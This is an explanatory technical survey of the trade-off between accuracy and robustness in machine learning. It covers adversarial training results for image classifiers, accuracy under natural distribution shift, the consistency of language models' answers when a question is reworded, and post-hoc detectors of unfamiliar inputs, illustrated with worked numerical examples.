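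*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but at least one published result is better. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is below the original 75.28% but above every figure that has held up on the leaderboard. The clean accuracy is higher than that of any robust model there, but still 3.7 points below that of the best standard model.

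### The robust models that beat their baselines

Bunzel reports only two cases in which a robust model was more accurate than its matched standard model. The gains were 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and 0.39 points on ImageNet. Neither is good evidence that robustness came without a loss of accuracy, even if gains this small exceed chance.

The CIFAR-10 model was not an exact match. The figures fit a WideResNet-70-16 from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), with 95.74% accuracy, compared with a much smaller standard WideResNet-40-8, with 95.34%. In these names, the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times wider they are than in the basic design. Among the exact matches on CIFAR-10, the best robust model was 0.84 points less accurate than its standard counterpart.

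The robust model also had extra training images. In the experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues, extra images raised a standard network's accuracy by 1.2 points, three times the robust model's gain of 0.40 points here. Bunzel lists a standard WideResNet-28-10, which is also much smaller than the robust model, at 96.0%. Compared with that baseline, the robust model would be 0.26 points less accurate.

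A third model in Bunzel's results, a MeanSparse model, has 95.51% accuracy on the same benchmark. It is 0.17 points more accurate than the same small WideResNet-40-8, so the comparison has the same problem.

Bunzel counts the ImageNet case as an exact match. Extra data probably doesn't explain it, since 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used none, but a weak baseline might. The margin would fit ViT-B + ConvStem, a vision transformer with 76.30% accuracy in the list by Croce and colleagues, but I can't be certain from the margin alone that this is the model.

 

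If that is the model, its baseline was 75.91%. This would be low, since a standard ResNet-50, a smaller and older network, scores 76.52% in the same list, and the median baseline in Bunzel's ImageNet comparison is 83.12%. The match would also be inexact, because ConvStem replaces the first layer of the usual design. Even for the same standard design, published accuracies can differ by more than 0.4 points. Bunzel lists the standard WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0% on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists it at 94.78%.

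### Millions of generated images

The largest improvements have come from more training data, which fits the view that a shortage of examples limits adversarial training. Researchers train a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image over many small steps, and use it to generate millions of labelled images that resemble the dataset. They then run adversarial training on a mixture of generated and real images.

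These are results on RobustBench for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, at the ℓ∞ budget.

| Generated images | Year | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million, from a better diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The quality of the generated images seems to matter at least as much as their number. Going from 1 million images to 100 million added 0.2 points of clean accuracy, while using 50 million from a better generator added 4.5. Other training details also changed between these papers, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. Bartoldson and colleagues later used 300 million higher-quality images and a somewhat larger network to reach 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

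Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing only the share of generated images in the mixture. With real images alone, their network had 77.2% accuracy and 56.9% adversarial accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated images, those figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, so both adversarial accuracies are probably a little high, but a gain of about 17 points on each measure is far too large for that to matter.

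### Large vision transformers

The network in that test was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Transformers tend to memorise small datasets, and earlier robust transformers had done worse than WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained theirs with TRADES, using 50 million generated images. Their smaller transformer, with 85 million weights, reached 94.35% accuracy and 71.31% adversarial accuracy. A WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights, trained with the same number of generated images, reached 93.25% and 70.69%.

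Larger networks and longer training improved both measures again. A transformer with 302 million weights reached 94.75% accuracy and 72.17% adversarial accuracy after 2,000 passes through the training data, and 95.76% and 74.97% after 10,000. On CIFAR-100, a network of the same size reached 82.45% and 44.07%, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the best WideResNet on RobustBench.

Wu and colleagues also varied β, the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. For this network, raising β from 2 to 3 lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and raised adversarial accuracy by only 0.1 points. Raising it from 3 to 6 lowered both.

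At the ℓ2 budget, the large transformer had 97.0% accuracy and 86.1% adversarial accuracy. It was more accurate than the standard WideResNet-28-10 in Bunzel's comparison, but the two networks differ in design, size and training data. To measure how much adversarial training reduced the transformer's accuracy, one would have to train the same model on the same generated images without adversarial training. Wu and colleagues instead compare theirs with other robust models.

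### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

Another approach, MixedNUTS (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), combines a standard network with an adversarially trained one without training either further. It adjusts their class scores, converts the scores to probabilities and averages them.

Suppose we average the probabilities from two networks, giving the robust one 60% of the weight and the standard one 40%. On an ordinary cat photo, the robust network wrongly gives dog 0.5 and cat 0.4, while the standard network gives cat 0.99. The average is about 0.64 for cat and 0.30 for dog, so the combined prediction is correct. Now suppose an attacker alters another cat photo so that the standard network gives dog 0.99. If the robust network still gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.05, the average is about 0.54 for cat and 0.43 for dog, and the combined prediction is still correct.

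If the robust network had assigned only 0.7 to cat and 0.2 to dog, the attack would have succeeded. The mixture therefore works best if the robust network is much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS applies a nonlinear function to the scores to widen that difference.

The next table compares MixedNUTS with a similar robust network used alone. Each cell gives accuracy and then adversarial accuracy.

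| Dataset | Robust network alone | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25%, 70.69% | 95.19%, 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22%, 42.66% | 83.08%, 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of adversarial accuracy. Many users would accept this trade-off, which is much better than adversarial training usually offers, but running two networks takes more compute than running one.

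### A spare class for hard examples

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, attribute the trade-off to requiring that an altered photo get the same label as the original. In their tests on CIFAR-10, up to 40% of altered photos were misclassified under all four training methods. They take this as a sign that the requirement is too strict.

DUCAT adds a spare class for each original class, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs, including "cat" and "spare cat". For an ordinary cat photo, the training label puts most of its weight on "cat" and the rest on "spare cat". For an attacked cat photo, the label puts more weight on "spare cat". When the network is in use, a final step converts "spare cat" back to "cat", so either answer counts as correct for a cat photo.

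On CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT to ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.8% and adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 58.6%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 56.6% to 70.7% and adversarial accuracy from 25.0% to only 25.2%. Adding DUCAT to TRADES helped much less. On CIFAR-10, it raised adversarial accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

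The CIFAR-10 gain with ordinary adversarial training is surprisingly large. With it, a small network trained without extra data matches a similar one on RobustBench that used 100 million generated images and has 87.35% accuracy and 58.50% adversarial accuracy. The attack's goal is worth checking, because an attack on the twenty raw outputs might stop once it had moved a photo from "cat" to "spare cat", which does no harm. An attacker who knows about the final step would look for changes that end in "dog" or "spare dog".

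Wang and colleagues found a related weakness in an early version of DUCAT, which assigned ordinary photos entirely to the original classes and attacked photos entirely to the spare ones. It did very well against the ten-step PGD attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. The divided labels largely fixed this, though an attack designed for DUCAT would be a more convincing test.

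### Gentler treatment near the boundary

Two later methods change what the network learns from photos close to its decision boundary. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) argues that adversarial training overcorrects on altered photos that still fool the network. According to the paper, training makes the network's internal response to these photos almost the same as its response to the originals, so the network learns to ignore the alteration. The paper's method, RPAT, instead encourages the internal response to change smoothly as the alteration grows.

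In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how training photos near the decision boundary affect robustness and accuracy. They selected photos that the network classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the attacks on these photos during training hardly changed the network's final robustness, and weakening them by a suitable amount raised its accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other photos made the network much less robust.

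The RAAT method therefore makes smaller changes to photos near the boundary. It also makes two versions of each photo, for example by cropping it differently, then attacks both and blends the attacked versions. It trains the network so that its prediction for the blended photo matches the blend of its predictions for the two versions before the attack.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT reached 83.7% accuracy and 47.9% adversarial accuracy, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, RAAT raised adversarial accuracy by 0.5 points and left accuracy about the same. Wang and colleagues also built a version of RAAT on top of ReBAT, a strong earlier method, and compared it with RPAT on CIFAR-10.

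| Method | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| RPAT | 82.27% | 50.75% |
| RAAT on top of ReBAT | 82.76% | 51.65% |

These gains in both accuracy and robustness are small, and they are relative to other robust models. Bunzel lists a standard ResNet-18 at 93.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than nine points above the ResNet-18 trained with RAAT and about four points above the one trained with DUCAT.

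### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Adversarial examples can raise accuracy above that of a standard model when the aim is something other than resisting attacks. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance* (2022), Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues used them as data augmentation, training the network on the original photos together with altered copies. Their attack combines changes at several scales, so it can change single pixels by a tiny amount and whole blocks of pixels by more, for instance by darkening a patch of the photo.

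Training with these adversarial examples raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet by about 1.8 points over the same network trained without them. It also improved results on seven robustness tests, including ones with corrupted photos and sketches. Accuracy and shifted accuracy both rose over a standard baseline, but none of the methods above has clearly raised both accuracy and adversarial accuracy.

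But this is an easier goal than withstanding a strong attack. The network only needs to learn something useful from the altered photos, even if it still misclassifies many of them. Suppose a classifier gets every photo right under 99 out of 100 possible changes. Its accuracy under a randomly chosen change is 99%, but its adversarial accuracy is zero, because an attacker will always pick the change that makes it fail.

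A network trained to resist adversarial attacks can still do badly on images corrupted in other ways. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. The researchers add that adversarial training helps on average across the types of corruption in that test set, so fog is an unfavourable case.

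## Accuracy when the data change naturally

Adversarial training helps a network resist an attacker but usually makes it less accurate on ordinary photos. When the data change without an attacker, accuracy and robustness usually rise together. A classifier that does better on ordinary photos also tends to do better on photos from a new camera or a later year.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test data and on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a single line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

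| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a new test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife camera photos | Cameras in new places, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
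| Wildlife camera photos | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The line is straight only on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If the line passes through the origin with a slope of 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy on the original data should get 75.8% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% should get 91.9%.

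Miller and colleagues also varied network size, training time and the amount of training data, which moved models along the line but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks.

They offer a simple model of why this might happen. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and moves both clouds a fixed distance in the same random direction. For any linear classifier, the probit of shifted accuracy is close to α/γ times the probit of ordinary accuracy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one along which the classifier separates the classes, so the move has little effect on accuracy.

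The proof assumes that the shift in the data is unrelated to the classifier. The trend can disappear when an attacker chooses the shift after studying the classifier. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models with similar standard accuracy can differ enormously in adversarial accuracy.

Some natural shifts also break the pattern. Camelyon17 tests how well models detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on this test. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 photos gave an R² of only 0.44. Noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photos gave 0.93, consistent with the simple model. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks of the same design and found that accuracy does not reliably predict how well a network detects unfamiliar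 classes.

### Effective robustness

To measure effective robustness, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fitted a trend line to standard models and measured how far other models lie above it. For a model f, the formula is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − t(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is shifted accuracy and t is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. Suppose the trend predicts 63% for a model with 76% accuracy. If the model scores 66%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

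A model can also have high effective robustness because its ordinary accuracy is poor. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much a method changes a given model's accuracy on the shifted data. A useful method should have positive values of both.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 designed to be robust, in 213 conditions. On natural shifts, most of the methods used to make models robust gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy on the shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on the original test set predicts. Resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), and resistance to adversarial attacks was not correlated with it (r = −0.05).

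Adversarial training shows why both measures matter. In one test, a model had to classify the hardest of several nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the trend, but the ResNet-50 models among them were 8.5 points less accurate on these frames than their baselines. They lost less accuracy between the ordinary and the shifted frames only because they were less accurate on the ordinary frames to begin with.

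The result was better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. On this set, one adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate than its baseline. So adversarial training can help with some natural changes, but not consistently.

### More data and larger models

The main exception to these disappointing results was training on larger and more diverse datasets. One network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram photos had 1.5. These gains are small for so much data, and they were not reliable, since a network trained on 300 million Google photos was 0.23 points below the trend.

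Taori and colleagues then trained networks on smaller parts of ImageNet, with as few as 1/32 of the images in each class or as few as 125 classes, and effective robustness stayed the same. This suggests that the number of images matters less than what they add to the training data, but the experiment cannot establish this because every subset came from the same source and none was larger than ImageNet.

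Miller and colleagues later found that pre-training on ImageNet raised accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. For CIFAR-10 and satellite images, the pre-trained models stayed on the original line relating the two accuracies, but for wildlife cameras they followed a different one. This may be because ImageNet contains photos of animals from many angles, which would help when a camera is in a new place. Satellite images are always taken from above, so the extra angles would be less useful. If so, diverse data help when they contain the kind of variation that the shift brings.

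*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of gradual change, such as thickening snow or an increasingly cartoonish style. It measured how much accuracy each model lost relative to AlexNet, an old network. For one vision transformer design, adding a larger labelled dataset reduced this relative loss from 0.926 to 0.722. Self-supervised pre-training, which learns from images without using their labels, reduced it to between 0.636 and 0.732 with no additional images. The training method can therefore matter as much as the amount of data. However, unlike effective robustness, these figures don't correct for ordinary accuracy.

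Larger models also did better under these changes. To find out why, Dünkel and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy. Within one family of transformers, the remaining correlation between model size and accuracy on the changed data was −0.358. They conclude that larger models do better because their ordinary accuracy is higher, and that the extra weights give no further benefit.

That conclusion is tentative because the family has only five sizes. All five score 91% or 92% on the benchmark's unchanged images, but under the strongest changes accuracy rises steadily from 77% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest. At least on these images, size seems to help even among models with nearly equal accuracy on the unchanged versions.

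*CNS-Bench* also reports a small trade-off. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on a mixture of ImageNet photos and their generated images. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ordinary ImageNet photos. A method can pass both of Taori and colleagues' tests and still make a model less accurate on ordinary data.

### When a cue stops working

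A model can become more accurate by using a cue that later misleads it. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, whose training photos show most water birds in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The background helps a classifier label those photos correctly, but it can also lead the classifier to label a duck in a forest as a land bird.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use a formula for how much this matters. They treat the bird and its background as two independent bell-shaped signals and consider a linear classifier that combines them. Its accuracy on one group of photos is

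Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂))

where m₁ measures how clearly the bird itself reveals the class, m₂ does the same for the background, and τ is the relative weight that the classifier gives to the background. Φ converts a number on the probit scale back into a share. The sign is plus when the background matches the bird and minus when it misleads.

Suppose m₁ = m₂ = 2. A classifier that ignores the background (τ = 0) is right on 92.1% of photos, whether the background is matching or misleading. A classifier with τ = 0.5 is right on 97.1% of photos with a matching background and 73.6% of those with a misleading one. The table shows the overall accuracy of each classifier.

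| Share of photos with a matching background | Ignores the background | Uses the background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 92.1% | 95.9% |
| 85% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 85.4% |

Using the background raises ordinary accuracy by 3.8 points. It still helps when the share of matching backgrounds falls to 85%, so on that test the more accurate classifier would also appear more robust. The classifier that ignores the background is more accurate only when the share falls below about 79%. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can therefore rise together even when models depend on an unreliable cue, as long as the test weakens the cue only a little.

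*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results under a stronger shift, using handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but has the reverse relationship to it in the test. Standard methods stayed accurate where the colour cue still worked and did badly where it was reversed. The gap became much smaller when the researchers added a training set in which the cue was also reversed.

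Wang and colleagues also found that, in their artificial data, training on adversarially perturbed examples could make a classifier rely either more or less on the misleading cue. The effect depended on how strongly the cue was tied to the label and on whether it was easier to learn than the real signal. This may help explain why adversarial training improves shifted accuracy on some datasets but not on others.

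In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) describe the conflict in causal terms. A model can raise its ordinary accuracy by using any correlation that holds in the training environment, whether or not it reflects a stable mechanism. They propose judging a model by its interventional accuracy, which is its accuracy after something in the process that produces the data has changed, such as when the ducks are moved into the forest. A model that relies on stable causes of the label should keep working, while one that relies on the background should fail.

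The causal approach explains the trade-off well, but resolves it mainly by changing the goal. In the example above, a classifier that ignores the background still loses 3.8 points on ordinary photos, and the causal approach treats that loss as acceptable. It also requires knowing which cues are stable, and Binkyte and colleagues accept that researchers generally cannot learn this from observational data alone.

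### Inverse correlations in real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in real data where classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on shifted data. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random starting points and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Among the classifiers produced from the same network, those that were more accurate on hospitals seen in training were less accurate on the new hospital, and this held for nearly all ten networks.

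The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed the members of each set to rely on different features, which produced a wider range of accuracy. Shifted accuracy rose with ordinary accuracy up to a point and then fell, as if the classifiers had started to learn details specific to the familiar hospitals. In further experiments without the penalty, ordinary and shifted accuracy were inversely correlated to some degree on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of research papers from different years.

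Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern. It vanished when Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together. The starting networks performed so differently on data from the new hospital that their differences hid the smaller trend within each group.

Choosing models by ordinary accuracy can also hide a trade-off. Researchers often save a network at several points in training and keep the version with the highest accuracy on familiar data. If a different version is best on shifted data, they discard it before testing it there, and a study of the remaining models will find no trade-off. To avoid this, researchers need some shifted data, or at least a good idea of what will change, because they can't tell from ordinary accuracy which version to keep.

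These results show that the trend is not always positive, but they don't establish that inverse trends are common, since Teney and colleagues searched for them on datasets that researchers already use to study failures under shift.

### Subsets that the average hides

A dataset with a strong positive trend can also contain many examples that follow the opposite trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method, OODSelect, to find such examples.

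OODSelect starts with between 710 and 4,200 trained models per dataset and a record of which shifted examples each model got right. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the selection close to a chosen size.

The next table gives the largest subsets for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

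| Shifted test data | All examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about different groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photos from a new dataset | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, a new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
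| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Across all the X-rays, the correlation was 0.85. On a subset of 50,000 it was −0.83, so the positive trend must come from the other 21,433. The 250 sketches are much weaker evidence of a widespread problem.

Anyone who searches through tens of thousands of examples will find some that fit the desired pattern by chance. A good model will sometimes misread an X-ray that a poor model happens to get right, and an optimiser could collect thousands of such cases. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected examples with 60% of the models, tuned the method with another 20% and measured the correlation on the last 20%. A correlation due only to luck in the first group of models should disappear in the last, but the negative correlations remained, though they were weaker when the two groups used different families of network.

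Random subsets kept the positive trend. Small subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, so OODSelect was doing more than collecting hard or mislabelled examples. This second control is weak for the smallest subsets, though, because if every model gets all of the examples wrong, accuracy doesn't vary between models and no correlation can be measured.

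The larger limitation is that the final test used new models but the same X-rays. It shows that better models do worse on these particular X-rays, but not that they would do worse on new X-rays of some recognisable kind. To show that, researchers would need to find a subset in one half of the images, describe what its members have in common, and test whether better models also do worse on images in the other half that fit the description.

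There is less evidence that the subsets are coherent than that they exist. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. In the X-ray subset, one category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68% of the images, compared with 61% overall. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected photos apart, but the results were inconsistent. In addition, a correlation measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is, so even a correlation of −0.9 may accompany a small loss of accuracy.

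### Whether benchmarks leave out the harmful shifts

The mild shifts in popular benchmarks could also explain why ordinary training has matched algorithms designed to work on new kinds of data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared them on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best results. This is surprising if unreliable cues are a serious problem, since many of those algorithms aim to ignore them.

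Salaudeen et al. argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the benchmarks are flawed. They derive conditions under which a shift in the data reveals that a model depends on an unreliable cue. Under these conditions, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data no longer rise together along a line. Most of the leading datasets in their audit do show such a line, so they are probably poor tests of whether a model has avoided unreliable cues. Salaudeen et al. recommend looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations.

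Whether this is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is for. If real shifts usually weaken a cue only slightly, as in the 85% row of the Waterbirds example, then a benchmark with mild shifts measures average performance fairly, and the most accurate model is usually the right choice. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a model can have a good average and still fail a particular group of patients. The positive trend is good evidence about average accuracy under familiar kinds of shift, but poor evidence about accuracy on the groups for which a cue fails.

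### Consistency when the wording changes

For language models, a common natural change is a new way of asking the same question. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. Each model answered 100 questions from each dataset under 24 conditions, which varied the phrasing, the number of worked examples, the amount of random clutter in the text and the randomness of the model's output. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

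Average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that consistency mostly follows from mastering a task, and that researchers may not need to work on it separately.

Part of the relationship is arithmetic. Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly under each of two wordings. It gets a share 1 − a wrong under the first and the same share wrong under the second. Even if these are entirely different questions, it misses at most 2(1 − a) of them under one wording or the other. It is therefore right on both at least

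1 − 2(1 − a) = 2a − 1

of the time. A model with 95% accuracy must be right under both wordings on at least 90% of questions, while one with 60% accuracy might manage only 20%.

This guarantee gets much weaker as the number of versions grows. With 24 versions, it is 1 − 24(1 − a), which is 28% for a model with 97% accuracy, and there is no guarantee below about 96% accuracy. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of questions, far above the guaranteed minimum.

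Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a model whose mistakes are independent from one version to the next, which would be consistent on only 33% to 54% of the film reviews. This baseline is easy to beat, because a model that gets an easy question right in one version will usually get it right in the others. Much of the remaining relationship may reflect how many questions in each dataset are easy for the model.

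Models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored within a point of each other on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. The high overall figure comes partly from mixing very easy datasets with very hard ones.

A model can also be consistently wrong. In a separate benchmark that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues analysed, one small Llama model had 4% accuracy on financial questions but a robustness score of 63%, the highest of the 14 models listed. The benchmark measures robustness by how much a model's score varies between versions of a question, so a model that always fails gets a perfect robustness score.

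The relationship between accuracy and robustness also depends on how robustness is defined. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) defines it as a narrow range of results when researchers train the same model 100 times from different random starting points. More accurate forecasting models had narrower ranges, but image classifiers showed no statistically significant relationship between the two.

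## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with an already trained classifier

A wildlife classifier that works well on images from a new camera will still label a passing truck as an animal. A post-hoc detector is meant to flag such inputs by computing a familiarity score from the trained classifier, without changing the classifier's weights.

The detector does not change the label the classifier gives to any input, so it cannot lower accuracy. Its drawback is that it wrongly rejects some familiar inputs. Accuracy and detection can also conflict indirectly, because some training methods that raise accuracy make detection worse.

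### How the scores work

A classifier's last layer outputs class scores called logits. The earlier cat photo has logits of 5.2, 3.1 and 0.4 for cat, dog and horse. Suppose a truck photo gets 2.2, 0.1 and −2.6, each 3 lower. Three common detectors use only the logits, written v₁, v₂ and so on.

| Score | Formula | Cat photo | Truck photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest value of e^(vⱼ) / Σₖ e^(vₖ) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
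| Maximum logit | largest vⱼ | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Energy | log Σⱼ e^(vⱼ) | 5.32 | 2.32 |

The maximum softmax probability, the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016, is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class. It cannot separate these two photos, because dividing by the sum cancels any change that adds the same amount to every logit. The maximum logit and the energy score keep that change, so they can separate the photos. Energy stays close to the maximum logit because the largest term makes up most of the sum.

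The example is extreme, but *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) found a similar weakness in real networks. The last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers called features. During training, the features grew much larger for photos of familiar classes than for photos of unfamiliar ones. The maximum logit keeps this difference, while the softmax probability loses much of it.

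A fourth score ignores the logits and uses the distance to the training data:

score = −‖f − fₖ‖₂

where f is the list of features for the new photo and fₖ is the list for its k-th nearest training photo. The truck should have features unlike those of any animal in the training set, so its score should be very negative. A method called GRAM also looks at earlier layers, and compares how the features in each layer vary together with how they vary on training photos.

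Some detectors alter the network's internal values before they compute a score. ReAct, for example, clips unusually large features. Clipping could change the predicted class, but the user can take the prediction from the original network and use the clipped features only for detection.

A detector that relies on one score may miss an attack that changes the classifier's answer without changing that score. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) therefore combines three signals from the same network: energy, how fragile the decision is near its boundary, and how consistent the network's response stays when the image is transformed. On four ImageNet-scale networks, the combination had a higher mean AUROC under adversarial changes than any of 15 other post-hoc detectors. However, the attacks were not adapted to the detector, and an attack designed to evade all three signals at once would be a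 harder test.

### The cost of rejecting familiar inputs

At the threshold used for FPR95, the detector rejects 5% of familiar inputs. The harm from these false alarms depends on whether the classifier would have labelled the inputs correctly.

The original ResNet-50 labels 76.19% of ImageNet test photos correctly. If the detector rejects 5% of the photos at random, 0.95 × 76.19%, or 72.4%, of all the photos are both accepted and correctly labeled. If it rejects only mislabeled photos, that share stays at 76.19%, and accuracy among the accepted photos rises to 80.2%. In the worst case, it rejects only correctly labeled photos, and the share falls to 71.2%.

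A loss of four or five points may be acceptable if a person checks the rejected photos, but it is a bigger problem if the system discards them. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than three million small objects falling through a prototype industrial sorting machine. They consider rejecting 5% of good items "typically unacceptable" in practice, so they also test a threshold that accepts 99% of them.

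The detectors wrongly accept many more unfamiliar objects under the stricter requirement. The next table gives the share each detector accepted, averaged over four food-sorting tasks and two network designs.

| Detector | Other foods, at 95% | Other foods, at 99% | Non-food, at 95% | Non-food, at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 35.7% | 54.6% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Distance to training features | 43.8% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 57.9% |
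| Maximum logit | 59.1% | 79.1% | 48.6% | 71.1% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.8% | 87.8% | 60.7% | 82.5% |

GRAM was the best of the 22 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested. Although its AUROC for non-food objects was 94%, it accepted more than a third of them at the 99% threshold. Some of its mistakes would be obvious to a person. With a classifier for types of almond and the looser 95% threshold, it accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts. The classifiers were 93% to 96% accurate, so high accuracy did not make them reliable detectors.

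Vaze and colleagues measure both kinds of mistake with the open-set classification rate (OSCR). It compares the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly with the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts, summarised over all thresholds. With a perfect detector, OSCR would equal accuracy. A ResNet-50 with 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet had an OSCR of 67.0% when the unfamiliar classes were very different from the training classes, and 63.4% when they were similar.

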